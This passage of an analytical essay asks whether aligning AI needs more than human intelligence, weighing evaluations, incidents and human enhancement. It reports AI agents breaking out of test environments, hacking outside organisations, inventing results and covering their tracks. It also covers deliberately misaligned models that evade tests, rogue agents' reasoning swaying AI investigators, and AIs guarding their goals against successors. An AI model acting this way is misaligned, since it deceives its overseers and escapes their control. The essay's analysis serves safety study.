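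*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in research with AI agents, especially in coming up with ideas. Human ideas did not help Chen's agents, but the tasks were different. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of benchmarks, which requires someone to decide what is worth measuring, while Chen's agents were given their benchmarks. People may therefore remain useful longest at deciding what counts as success, which is where agents would find a mistake hardest to correct.

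### Are newer models easier to align?

If T(x) were approaching x, each generation should be harder to align than the one before. Leike says the opposite has happened so far, with frontier models becoming more aligned with every iteration. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in tests of hacking skill. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 later in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

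These ratings depend on how a model behaves, what it could do if it were misaligned, and how well the company guards it, so they don't measure the difficulty of alignment. A better-behaved model can still be riskier than its predecessor. Anthropic changed its rating because it had become less sure of its judgement, which is compatible with Leike's view that average behaviour is improving.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because experience with earlier Claude models makes it unlikely in the current ones. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change is what would happen at the edge of a gap, where the record of earlier models would look good until the first failure. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

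The tests may be losing their value. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, and that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish released models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one named Hacker-Opus. If a test cannot identify a deliberately misaligned model, improving scores are weak evidence that alignment is getting easier. They are not evidence that it is getting harder, either, and for now nobody can say with confidence which way T(x) is moving.

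At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the first stage of training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment first, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it adds very little time for work on a research problem of unknown difficulty. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

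## What such a world would look like, and how we could tell

People could live in a world where alignment needs more than human intelligence without knowing it. Nobody seems to have described such a world in detail. We can deduce its main features from the order of C, T and D, but each deduction also relies on an assumption that might be false.

### Real progress and no solution

Any mind that solves alignment must have a capability of at least T, which is 130 in the running example, where civilisation is at 100. If people also cannot align a system at 130, the first mind able to solve alignment will be one that no human knew how to align. A bootstrapping chain might get around this by preserving good motives up to 130, or the mind might belong to an enhanced human. Otherwise, its makers will have used training methods that worked on weaker systems and hoped they would still work.

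More money and more researchers would still achieve a great deal, but they could only bring actual research closer to C, because C already assumes a well-organised humanity doing its best. If today's field works at 60, a much larger budget might take it to 80, and an effort on the scale of a world war might take it to 95. Models would lie less often and tests would catch more faults. These improvements would be real, but the solution would still be at 130, and nobody could measure the remaining distance.

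Researchers also tend to work where they can see results, so progress would look best on the faults that people can measure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, for example, the demons seem by any record they keep to be getting better at managing humans, but their captive has learned to flatter them and hand in barely acceptable work.

Every human claim to have solved alignment would be false in this world, and some would be convincing. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their method is good enough. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one makes this mistake, and that developer is the most likely to build a superintelligence. The caution of the most confident developer would therefore matter much more than the caution of the average one.

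### What the first capable mind happens to be like

If nobody can deliberately align the first mind at 130, the outcome depends on the dispositions it happens to get from training. An honest and helpful mind could explain how to align its successors, as Good hoped, but one with other aims could use the same knowledge to align its successors with those aims, because a method for giving a system chosen goals works no matter who chooses them.

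There are reasons to expect AI models to have fairly good dispositions. Transformer quotes Amodei's view that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the huge amounts of human writing companies first train them on. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if he had to choose between the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, it would be close, but he would probably pick Claude's. The economist Robin Hanson goes further, writing in Overcoming Bias' *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* that today's language models seem more law-abiding than most people and seem to value humans more.

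The first capable AI might not need humanlike motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) answers one of Yudkowsky and Soares's central arguments by saying that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, an AI with bizarre motives could still honestly explain how to align its successor, as long as its training worked for that request.

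But people have only seen how current models behave while humans are in charge. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only after giving away his kingdom. Greater intelligence might not fix a model's flaws. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a serial killer doesn't necessarily become a better person by becoming more intelligent and disciplined.

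Good values may also not last. Hanson says that most minds, human or artificial, have values spread over many parts, so the values change when the parts do. This doesn't alarm him much, because he thinks human values drift quickly too and that AIs are decades away from being able to dominate the world. Under the hypothesis, drift may matter less than he suggests. If people could use a solution to alignment to keep later systems stable, the first capable mind would only have to keep its good values long enough to find that solution and explain it.

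### AIs with the same problem

Systems above human level but below 130 could have the same problem. An AI at 115 with goals of its own might want a more capable successor to pursue them. But it could not reliably give those goals to a successor at 144, at least if aligning a system to an AI's goals is as hard as aligning it to human ones.

Such an AI might therefore prefer not to improve itself, as the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. In his view, the usual reasons for fearing superintelligence also apply to the AI that would create it. He says words like "fear" can be read as metaphors, because the argument only requires that AIs act as if they had goals to protect.

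Salib sees two problems with the idea that an AI might have an advantage over people in aligning its successor because it could copy over its own objective function, the formula its programmers wrote to score it during training. First, if the formula rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor is a rival. Second, even if both systems are trained on one shared score, neither may care about the score. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting, which the original AI would consider a waste of metal.

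Researchers have seen this happen on a small scale. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

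An AI could avoid retraining by running exact copies of itself, but the copies would compete if each wanted to maximise the metal it bent itself. Faster hardware would be less risky, though getting it might mean building a chip factory, which people could notice. The AI could also improve itself in small steps and undo any step that changed its goals. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib replies that the changed system would want to keep its new goals, so it would not undo the step. The AI might predict the change and stop just before it, but he doubts this would work unless the AI understood its own internals very well.

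Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version. Salib rates how dangerous each of the six possible orders initially looks for people.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
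| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment, because easier abilities should usually come first. Most people understand the risk well enough to follow *Terminator 2*, only a few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He adds that alignment is likely to come before self-improvement only if it is the easier problem, in which case people should be able to solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

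He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human capability, at least if the AIs can influence it. He thinks this is good news, because alignment would be about as hard for the AIs as for people, and people might solve it first. But if alignment needs more than human intelligence, people as they are now cannot solve it first, however long the plateau lasts.

MIRI expects no plateau and thinks systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that it helps but weighs this against the risk of losing the goal altogether, so whether an AI improves itself depends largely on how well it can align its successor.

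frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, loves this argument but disagrees with it. The post accepts that AIs might slow down or refuse to build successors, but gives ways in which they could go ahead even though alignment is hard. One is that machine values may be "wider" than human ones. People are comfortable only in a narrow range of temperatures, while robots can work in a much wider range, and the same may be true of values. People would hate a future that had almost everything they care about but lacked one thing, such as a world of seemingly happy people with no conscious experience. An AI might be able to accept much larger errors in its successor's values.

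Suppose a training method misses its target by up to ten points in either direction, with every result equally likely. Someone who can accept errors of up to one point has a 10% chance of getting an acceptable successor. An AI that can accept errors of up to eight points has an 80% chance with the same method.

It isn't clear that AI values are wide. Salib's metal-bender has narrow values, and a model that picked up its motives from human writing might have them too. The narrowness of human values also matters less under Carlsmith's modest standard, which doesn't require an AI to share all of them. Still, as frmsaul points out, Salib has to assume that T is about the same for AIs as for people. If T is lower for AIs, a misaligned system at 115 could build successors that suit it long before anyone could build one that suits people.

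AIs might also go ahead even if alignment is just as hard for them. An AI that doesn't care whether its goals survive wouldn't hold back to protect them, and if more careful AIs do hold back, the careless ones will improve first. An AI that does care may expect its developer to replace it within months anyway. Refusing to help wouldn't then preserve its goals, and a successor it had helped to shape might be more likely to share them. Developers could also retrain a model that refused, or use a different one.

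When Salib first published his argument, in May 2023, AI did very little AI research. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so models do help to build their successors when people ask them to. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because his argument is about AIs with lasting goals of their own, and current models may not have them. For now, any restraint has to come from people. Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, says Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models autonomously "without meaningful human supervision or understanding".

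### What failure can tell us

Nobody has solved alignment yet, and some people take this as a sign that nobody can. Bayes' rule shows how much it should change their beliefs. They multiply the prior probability of each possible world by the chance that alignment would still be unsolved in that world, then divide each product by the sum of the products. The priors and chances here are invented.

| World | Prior | Chance of still being unsolved | Product | Posterior |
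|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 13% |
| Hard, but people can solve it | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Needs more than human intelligence | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Impossible | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 8% |

The probability of the hypothesis rises from 15% to 25%. Half of the probability that the easy world loses goes instead to the world where people can solve the problem but haven't yet.

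Further failure would raise the probability of the hypothesis only slowly. It would reach 32% after a second period with the same chances, and it would take seven periods in total to pass 50%. If one period is the roughly 25 years the field has existed, seven periods would take about 175 years, though a larger field would do the same work sooner.

We can't learn from failure alone whether aligning AI needs more than human intelligence or is impossible. Failure is certain in both cases, so the hypothesis stays three times as likely as impossibility however long people keep failing, and the two probabilities approach 75% and 25%. The difference matters for strategy because waiting for a better mind makes sense only if a solution exists.

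The 0.2 for an easy world may also be much too low. Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense includes building superintelligent agents, which nobody has done, so even an easy problem would probably still be unsolved. If the chance that it is still unsolved is 0.9 in the easy world and 0.95 in the hard one, the probability of the hypothesis rises only from 15% to 16%.

The good behaviour of recent models has changed more minds. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Going from 45% to 6.5% by Bayes' rule requires evidence about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if AI causes its extinction.

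Good behaviour alone is probably not very strong evidence that we live in an easy world. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have so far met only the easy version of misaligned personas, the harmful characters that a model can adopt. If models like today's had a 90% chance of behaving this well in an easy world and a 60% chance in a world where the hypothesis is true, their behaviour would favour the easy world by only 1.5 to 1. A commenter on the post was more optimistic, because probes of a model's internal activity had been very good at detecting deception in a model that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and had kept working even when researchers trained against them. That is better evidence than behaviour alone, though the researchers knew what they were looking for.

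Karnofsky warns in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that people may not be able to tell whether safety research has succeeded. He compares the difficulty to testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated operation to hide his drug use.

### Better evidence

A more useful test would compare running more copies of a model with using a more capable model. A developer could give an open alignment question to a thousand copies of a model, then to ten thousand, and then to a few copies of its successor. If the extra copies made much more progress, the question would mainly need more work, which human civilisation could also supply. If they added nothing and the successor found an answer, that would favour the hypothesis. The test only works if people can recognise the answer, and a single question wouldn't prove much.

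Researchers could also measure T(x) for weak systems. They would take one fault, let helpers of different strengths try to remove it from models of different strengths, and record the weakest helper that succeeded with each model. If that helper was ten points weaker than its model in one generation, five in the next and two in the one after, there might soon be a gap that no chain of systems could cross. If the margin held steady or grew, bootstrapping would look more promising. Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet 5 and an early Opus 4.8 provides one such measurement, for faults that people already understood.

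Investigations of real failures are another source of evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had broken out of test environments, invented results or covered their tracks. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The investigations would try to find out what "motives" lay behind the incidents and how training produced those motives.

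If investigators can usually find the cause of a misaligned behaviour, and removing it also prevents the behaviour in later and stronger models, people can probably solve alignment. If the causes stay obscure, or the behaviour keeps returning in new forms, it becomes more likely that alignment needs more than human intelligence, and also more likely that it is impossible.

Telling those two apart would take different evidence. A proof that no system could meet even Carlsmith's modest standard would show that alignment is impossible. A solution from a more capable mind would rule that out, provided that people could recognise the solution. An earlier hint might come from AIs with clear goals of their own. If they were reluctant to build successors, alignment would probably be hard for them too, and if they later lost that reluctance, they might have found an answer. But they might just be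 repeating an argument from their training data. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI should fear another.

### Is danger arriving before help?

If the hypothesis is true, much depends on whether D is below T. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a warning that D might be below T. The AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. They spent two months hacking through several systems without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of the company's internal data on the public internet.

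On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta reported a smaller case of its own.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late. Her judgement deserves some weight because she had studied the incident closely, but nobody has a way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover.

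These incidents prove very little about the danger level D. The agents' success in breaking in does not show that they were close to D. Nor does the fact that OpenAI stopped them show that they were below it, because they had mainly been trying to find out how a test scored them and might have been harder to stop if they had been trying to avoid being stopped.

The incidents reveal more about security in mid-2026, which partly determines D. OpenAI has since strengthened its security and monitoring, which should raise D, but advances in breaking encryption could lower it. In December 2026, after recent advances, the American government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Discussing this, thezvi warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance. If an AI could read its overseers' encrypted messages or forge their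 credentials, it might be beyond correction at a lower level of general capability.

OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. A longer inquiry might or might not have found more worrying motives.

We can learn a little more from the incidents if we score research and escape separately. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in but did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open-ended research question. So at least one model could help break into a company before it could do good research without a score to aim for. A plausible reason is that hacking is easy to train because an attempt usually either works or doesn't, while much of alignment research has no such test. One model and one research question are thin evidence, but if this explanation is right, escape skills may keep improving faster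 than the research skills people need.

METR's investigators also relied heavily on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the agents' records, because doing it by hand in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, and called it "very credulous". The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he doubts future investigators will be able to say the same.

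## Enhanced humans and emulated brains

Anyone who asks an AI to solve alignment faces the METR investigators' difficulty on a larger scale, because they can't be sure the AI is honest. The greater intelligence that the hypothesis calls for could instead come from a person with enhanced intelligence or a software copy of a person's brain.

### Motives first, intelligence second

Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they write that alignment does not look unsolvable to them, but that humans are nowhere near solving it. They say humans come "pre-aligned" in a way AIs don't, because the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced person would keep the same kind of brain and the same emotions.

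AI helpers and enhanced humans have opposite problems. Companies know how to make AI more capable but not how to give it motives they can rely on. An enhanced human would start with ordinary human motives, and the hard part would be the enhancement, which biologists can work on without first solving alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope for better judgement from enhanced humans, as well as better ideas. They compare people who think they have solved alignment to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold and had no reliable way to tell that feeling from real knowledge. Humans one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting a plan to work when it won't.

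Enhanced researchers would also make it easier to manage without checking the solution. Ordinary people still could not verify it, but they could judge whether to trust the people who found it, and several independent teams could examine each other's work. An enhanced human would also be easier to stop than an equally clever AI, because people can't copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than those trying to stop them. If research and escape have separate scores, an enhanced human could score 130 for research and still score well below D for escape.

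Human motives don't guarantee good behaviour, though. Von Neumann is said to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The King Lear problem applies to people as well as AIs, since nobody knows how a group would behave once it could build a superintelligence and could not be stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think people could manage the risk by choosing visibly altruistic researchers, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

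### What embryo selection could add

Embryo selection is the most readily available genetic method. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads each one's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

A short formula gives the expected gain in IQ points over an average embryo from the same parents:

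gain = z × 15 × √(v/2)

Here z is how far the best of n embryos is typically above the average, in standard deviations, and v is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score predicts. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The formula halves v because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people.

| Embryos | Score predicts 12% | Score predicts 33% | Score predicts 50% |
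|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 6 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 15 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 12 points | 20 points | 24 points |

Published estimates fit this fairly well. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found that choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 6 points. For comparison, one person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten, using estimates that common genetic variants can explain about a third of the variation.

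Extra embryos soon add little. Choosing from a hundred times as many only about doubles the gain, and a normal round of treatment produces far fewer than a hundred. Real gains would probably be smaller than those in the table, because polygenic scores partly reflect the homes children grow up in, and embryos from the same parents would usually grow up in the same home.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that embryo selection alone could have a significant effect on society, but probably not a drastic one. If every child gained 9 IQ points, about six times as many would score above 145. This would raise C, but it would take a generation and would produce more people like today's best researchers rather than people who surpass them.

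### Stronger genetic methods

Carl Shulman described a more powerful version, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. He developed it with Bostrom in their paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and pick again. Many generations of selection could take place before anyone is born. In theory this could raise a trait by several standard deviations, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, but nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

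Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence amplification, surveys ways to make people much smarter in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He thinks navigating the arrival of advanced AI will probably require philosophy that people alive now can't do in the few decades available. He therefore wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. Only about one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level, so we would not expect to find any in a population of eight billion.

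His preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell with a chosen genome. A laboratory could edit the DNA of stem cells, pick out the best chromosomes, or put cells repeatedly through meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm, and keep the best results. He calculates the effect as follows:

1. Choose a genome whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above the average.
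2. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is at least √0.12, or roughly a third.
3. The expected gain is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

This gain is very large but less than half of the target. If children with such genomes varied around their new average as much as other people vary around theirs, about one in ten thousand would reach seven standard deviations. A better score or exceptional parents would improve the odds. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had, which nobody can check without creating such a person.

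According to tsvibt, the main bottleneck is that a cell needs the right pattern of chemical marks on its DNA, as well as the right DNA. These marks control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right pattern to develop healthily. Scientists don't fully understand this pattern or know how to give it to a cell grown in a laboratory.

### Changing adult brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Gene editing could in principle change the relevant variants in an adult's brain cells, but it is hard to get the editing machinery into enough of them, and the machinery damages DNA. Many of the genes also have their effect in childhood. The overview gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit on the gain.

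Brain–computer interfaces, which Vinge expected to be part of an easier route than AI, have a more basic problem. As tsvibt points out, nobody knows what a computer should compute to help a brain with philosophy. He is more hopeful about using electrodes to connect parts of one brain, or the brains of different people, because neurons already work with other neurons. In 2024 he wrote that implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, that a major effect would probably take more than a million, and that current electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, but it isn't clear that this would make either of them much better at hard philosophical problems.

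He dismisses memory training, sleep, stimulants and most other familiar aids. They may help someone work closer to their best, but they don't raise the best anyone can do.

### When the first researchers would start work

In the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong genetic enhancement might be technically possible within 5 to 10 years if someone spent $200 million to $1 billion on it, though the children would then need to grow up.

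| Step | Fast | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the method | 5 years | 10 years |
| Pregnancy and birth | 1 year | 1 year |
| Childhood | 18 years | 20 years |
| Research training | 5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 29 years | 36 years |

If the effort started in late 2026, the first enhanced researchers would begin work between about 2056 and 2063. Some might begin sooner, since von Neumann had a doctorate at 22. Children selected as embryos with methods clinics can already use could begin around 2051, but they would have gained only a few IQ points.

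Even the slower column leaves out delays that caution would add. One commenter expects regulators to want a generation of lightly modified children to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tries larger changes. He estimates that the whole process would take about 50 years, though he calls this a wild guess. Alignment research would take more time after that, and Yudkowsky and Soares think even many enhanced researchers might need decades.

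Nobody in this debate seems to think enhancement could win a race against AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032" and that companies would first have to stop developing frontier AI. *New cause area*, a 2026 discussion of the proposal, answers the objection that AI will arrive too soon by saying that a pause comes first, but people would still need a way out of it. Having one in 40 years instead of 50, it says, might reduce the risk to humanity's survival by roughly a percentage point. That reduction is worth having if the estimate is right, but it depends on AI taking decades or on someone holding it back.

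### Would they be intelligent enough?

Judging by rarity alone, the most intelligent people alive should be about six standard deviations above the average, since roughly one person in a billion is that far above it. Benson-Tilsen's target is only one standard deviation higher, but many people would reach it, and they could work together.

Whether this takes humanity past T depends partly on whether alignment research can be split among many people. A few hundred exceptional people would add little if thousands of ordinary researchers can divide the work, but they could add a lot if one person has to understand how everything fits together. Enhancement also helps most if T is only slightly above C. If C is 100, enhancement might be enough to reach a T of 105, but nobody knows whether it could reach 130. There is no known way to convert IQ into research capability on this scale, and IQ tests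 don't measure anyone seven standard deviations above the average.

But enhanced people might not have to reach T. If the gap that could stop bootstrapping were narrow, enhanced researchers could align the first system beyond it, and AI could continue the alignment work from there. The researchers could also work on the next round of human enhancement, though each round would take another generation.

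Enhanced humans would need more than a high IQ to align AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that alignment depends unusually heavily on patience, wisdom, humility and the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. IQ measures these poorly, so selecting for it might not increase them much. One commenter estimates that several million people have IQs above 145 and observes that almost none of them work on AI risk, which he takes as evidence that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. It could also be evidence about incentives, since most people of any ability work on whatever their jobs and interests lead them to. The same incentives would apply to enhanced people, so they might not work on AI risk either.

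### Would AI speed up as much as alignment?

The same enhanced minds could work on making AI more capable. Suppose advanced AI is 40 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of work on both, AI arrives in 20 years and the solution in 30, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment work more than one and a half times as much as it speeds up AI development.

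Benson-Tilsen is one of the strongest advocates of enhancement, but he also wrote the most thorough list of reasons why it might speed up AI development more than efforts to make AI safe. He argues that theoretical AI research is held back by a shortage of difficult ideas, so cleverer people would help it a lot, and that it is hard to regulate because it doesn't need vast data centres. Companies would also pay enhanced people well to work on large training runs. AI researchers can run many experiments at once, and one new idea often leads to others. In alignment, a new insight often shows why a whole family of solutions can't work, and each researcher has to understand many of these insights before making progress. Enhancement would do least to speed up the work of persuading politicians and the public to restrain AI, which takes time and legwork.

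*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) makes the case for enhancement. Its main argument is that better thinking should help alignment, which allows no retries, more than AI development, which can rely on trial and error. tsvibt also expects cleverer researchers to find the danger more obvious, just as people who understand exponential growth worry about the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He adds that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI to do it.

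He also applies the reversal test from philosophy. Making people less intelligent would not seem to reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level happened to be the safest. So more intelligence would probably help. His second post raises a good objection to this argument, that today's institutions have adapted to people as they are and a sudden change in either direction could break them.

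In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that enhancing human intelligence would hasten superintelligence, because enhanced people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it would probably be better on balance to have more competent humans in charge when it arrived. This is convincing if their competence includes caution. But AI has advanced so quickly since then that enhanced people may not be in charge of the transition unless someone delays it.

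### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like them, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the processes inside the brain, so it would either have the memory or know that it didn't. This matters for motives too, because the point of using an emulation is that it would want what the person wanted, not just sound like them.

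To emulate a brain, researchers need to record its activity, map its structure, and run a model that combines the two. They have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But no method can record nearly all the neurons of any animal at once while distinguishing each signal. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

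In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human brain emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Such an emulation might be able to think for only a few seconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, notes that most estimates leave out learning. In a living brain, connections change over minutes, hours and days, and nobody knows the rules for these changes well enough to reproduce them. Without those rules, an emulation could answer a question but could not remember having answered it.

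The memo estimates that one working emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around $40,000 an hour to run. Hiring a person would be much cheaper. The emulation could think at most about five times as fast as a person, far short of the ten thousand or million times that Bostrom describes.

An accurate emulation would also be no more intelligent than the original. A thousand copies of a great mathematician could do a lot of work, which would help if alignment needs more time. If it needs greater intelligence, someone would have to alter the emulation, which might change its human motives. Antidepressants can change how people respond emotionally, and lack of sleep affects what they remember. Small errors in an emulation's rules for learning could have similar effects, and according to the memo, the result might be "effectively drunk or insane". Making an emulation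 much more intelligent would be a far bigger change than any of these. In the overview, tsvibt considers values more likely to drift in emulations than under most other methods, partly because the deeper brain regions that shape what people want are especially hard to model.

Bostrom had already warned in *Superintelligence* that trying to emulate the brain might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person closely enough to keep their motives. Daniel Eth noted in 2017 that Bostrom considers it less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch, because people could get it to work without understanding why it works. Companies have since built very capable AI with little help from recent neuroscience, which weakens this worry. The memo estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only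 about a day.

His other objection is harder to avoid. Emulations would eventually have to deal with AI too, since it can become much more powerful than any copy of a human brain. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of disaster. If emulations carry a 10% risk and reduce the later risk from AI to 20%, the total is 28%, only slightly lower. Developing emulations first would be worth the risk only if it made the later move to AI much safer.

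Emulations might help by giving people more time. Bostrom suggests that they could surpass humanity mainly in speed and numbers, without a sudden jump in the quality of thought, which might make the transition slower and easier to control. The reading guide *Superintelligence 27* gives a reason to doubt that the transition would be slower. An emulation may be useless until nearly every part works, so it could go from failure to success very quickly.

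### Consent, access and power

An adult can agree to a brain implant, but an embryo can't agree to an experimental change that might cause an illness at thirty. Scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it would destroy it, so the first volunteer would have to die with no guarantee that the copy would work. People would also have to decide what they owed to an emulation that could suffer, and whether it would be acceptable to switch it off.

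In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF, which became much more favourable after the first healthy IVF baby was born in 1978. But people who approve of IVF for infertile couples wouldn't necessarily approve of a programme to breed geniuses, especially if only rich families or one government could use it.

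Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone should be able to use the technology, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unfair and unworkable. An institute could still choose altruistic researchers from among the enhanced adults, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it could not control what the others did. Parents might choose an embryo in the hope that the child would help solve alignment, but the child might grow up to prefer other work, and the institute could not fairly hold them to a plan made before they were born.

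## When to build and when to wait

Enhanced researchers would take about thirty years to arrive, so they could help only if people delayed AI for that long. Whether any delay is worthwhile depends largely on the order of C, T and D, which determines whether more time can lead to a solution.

### What more time can buy

| Where T is | What ten more years of ordinary research could do | What else could make a delay worthwhile |
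|---|---|---|
| No higher than C | Find the solution | Nothing else is necessary |
| Above C, below D | Improve today's models, but not solve the problem | Time spent working with an AI helper between T and D |
| Above both C and D | The same | Better minds, a higher D, or a lasting decision not to build |
| Nowhere, as no solution exists | The same | A lasting decision not to build |

If people can solve alignment, they may mainly need more time. In the running example, civilisation at its best works at 100 and today's field at 60. If T is 90, the field needs to grow, organise itself better and have enough years to do the work.

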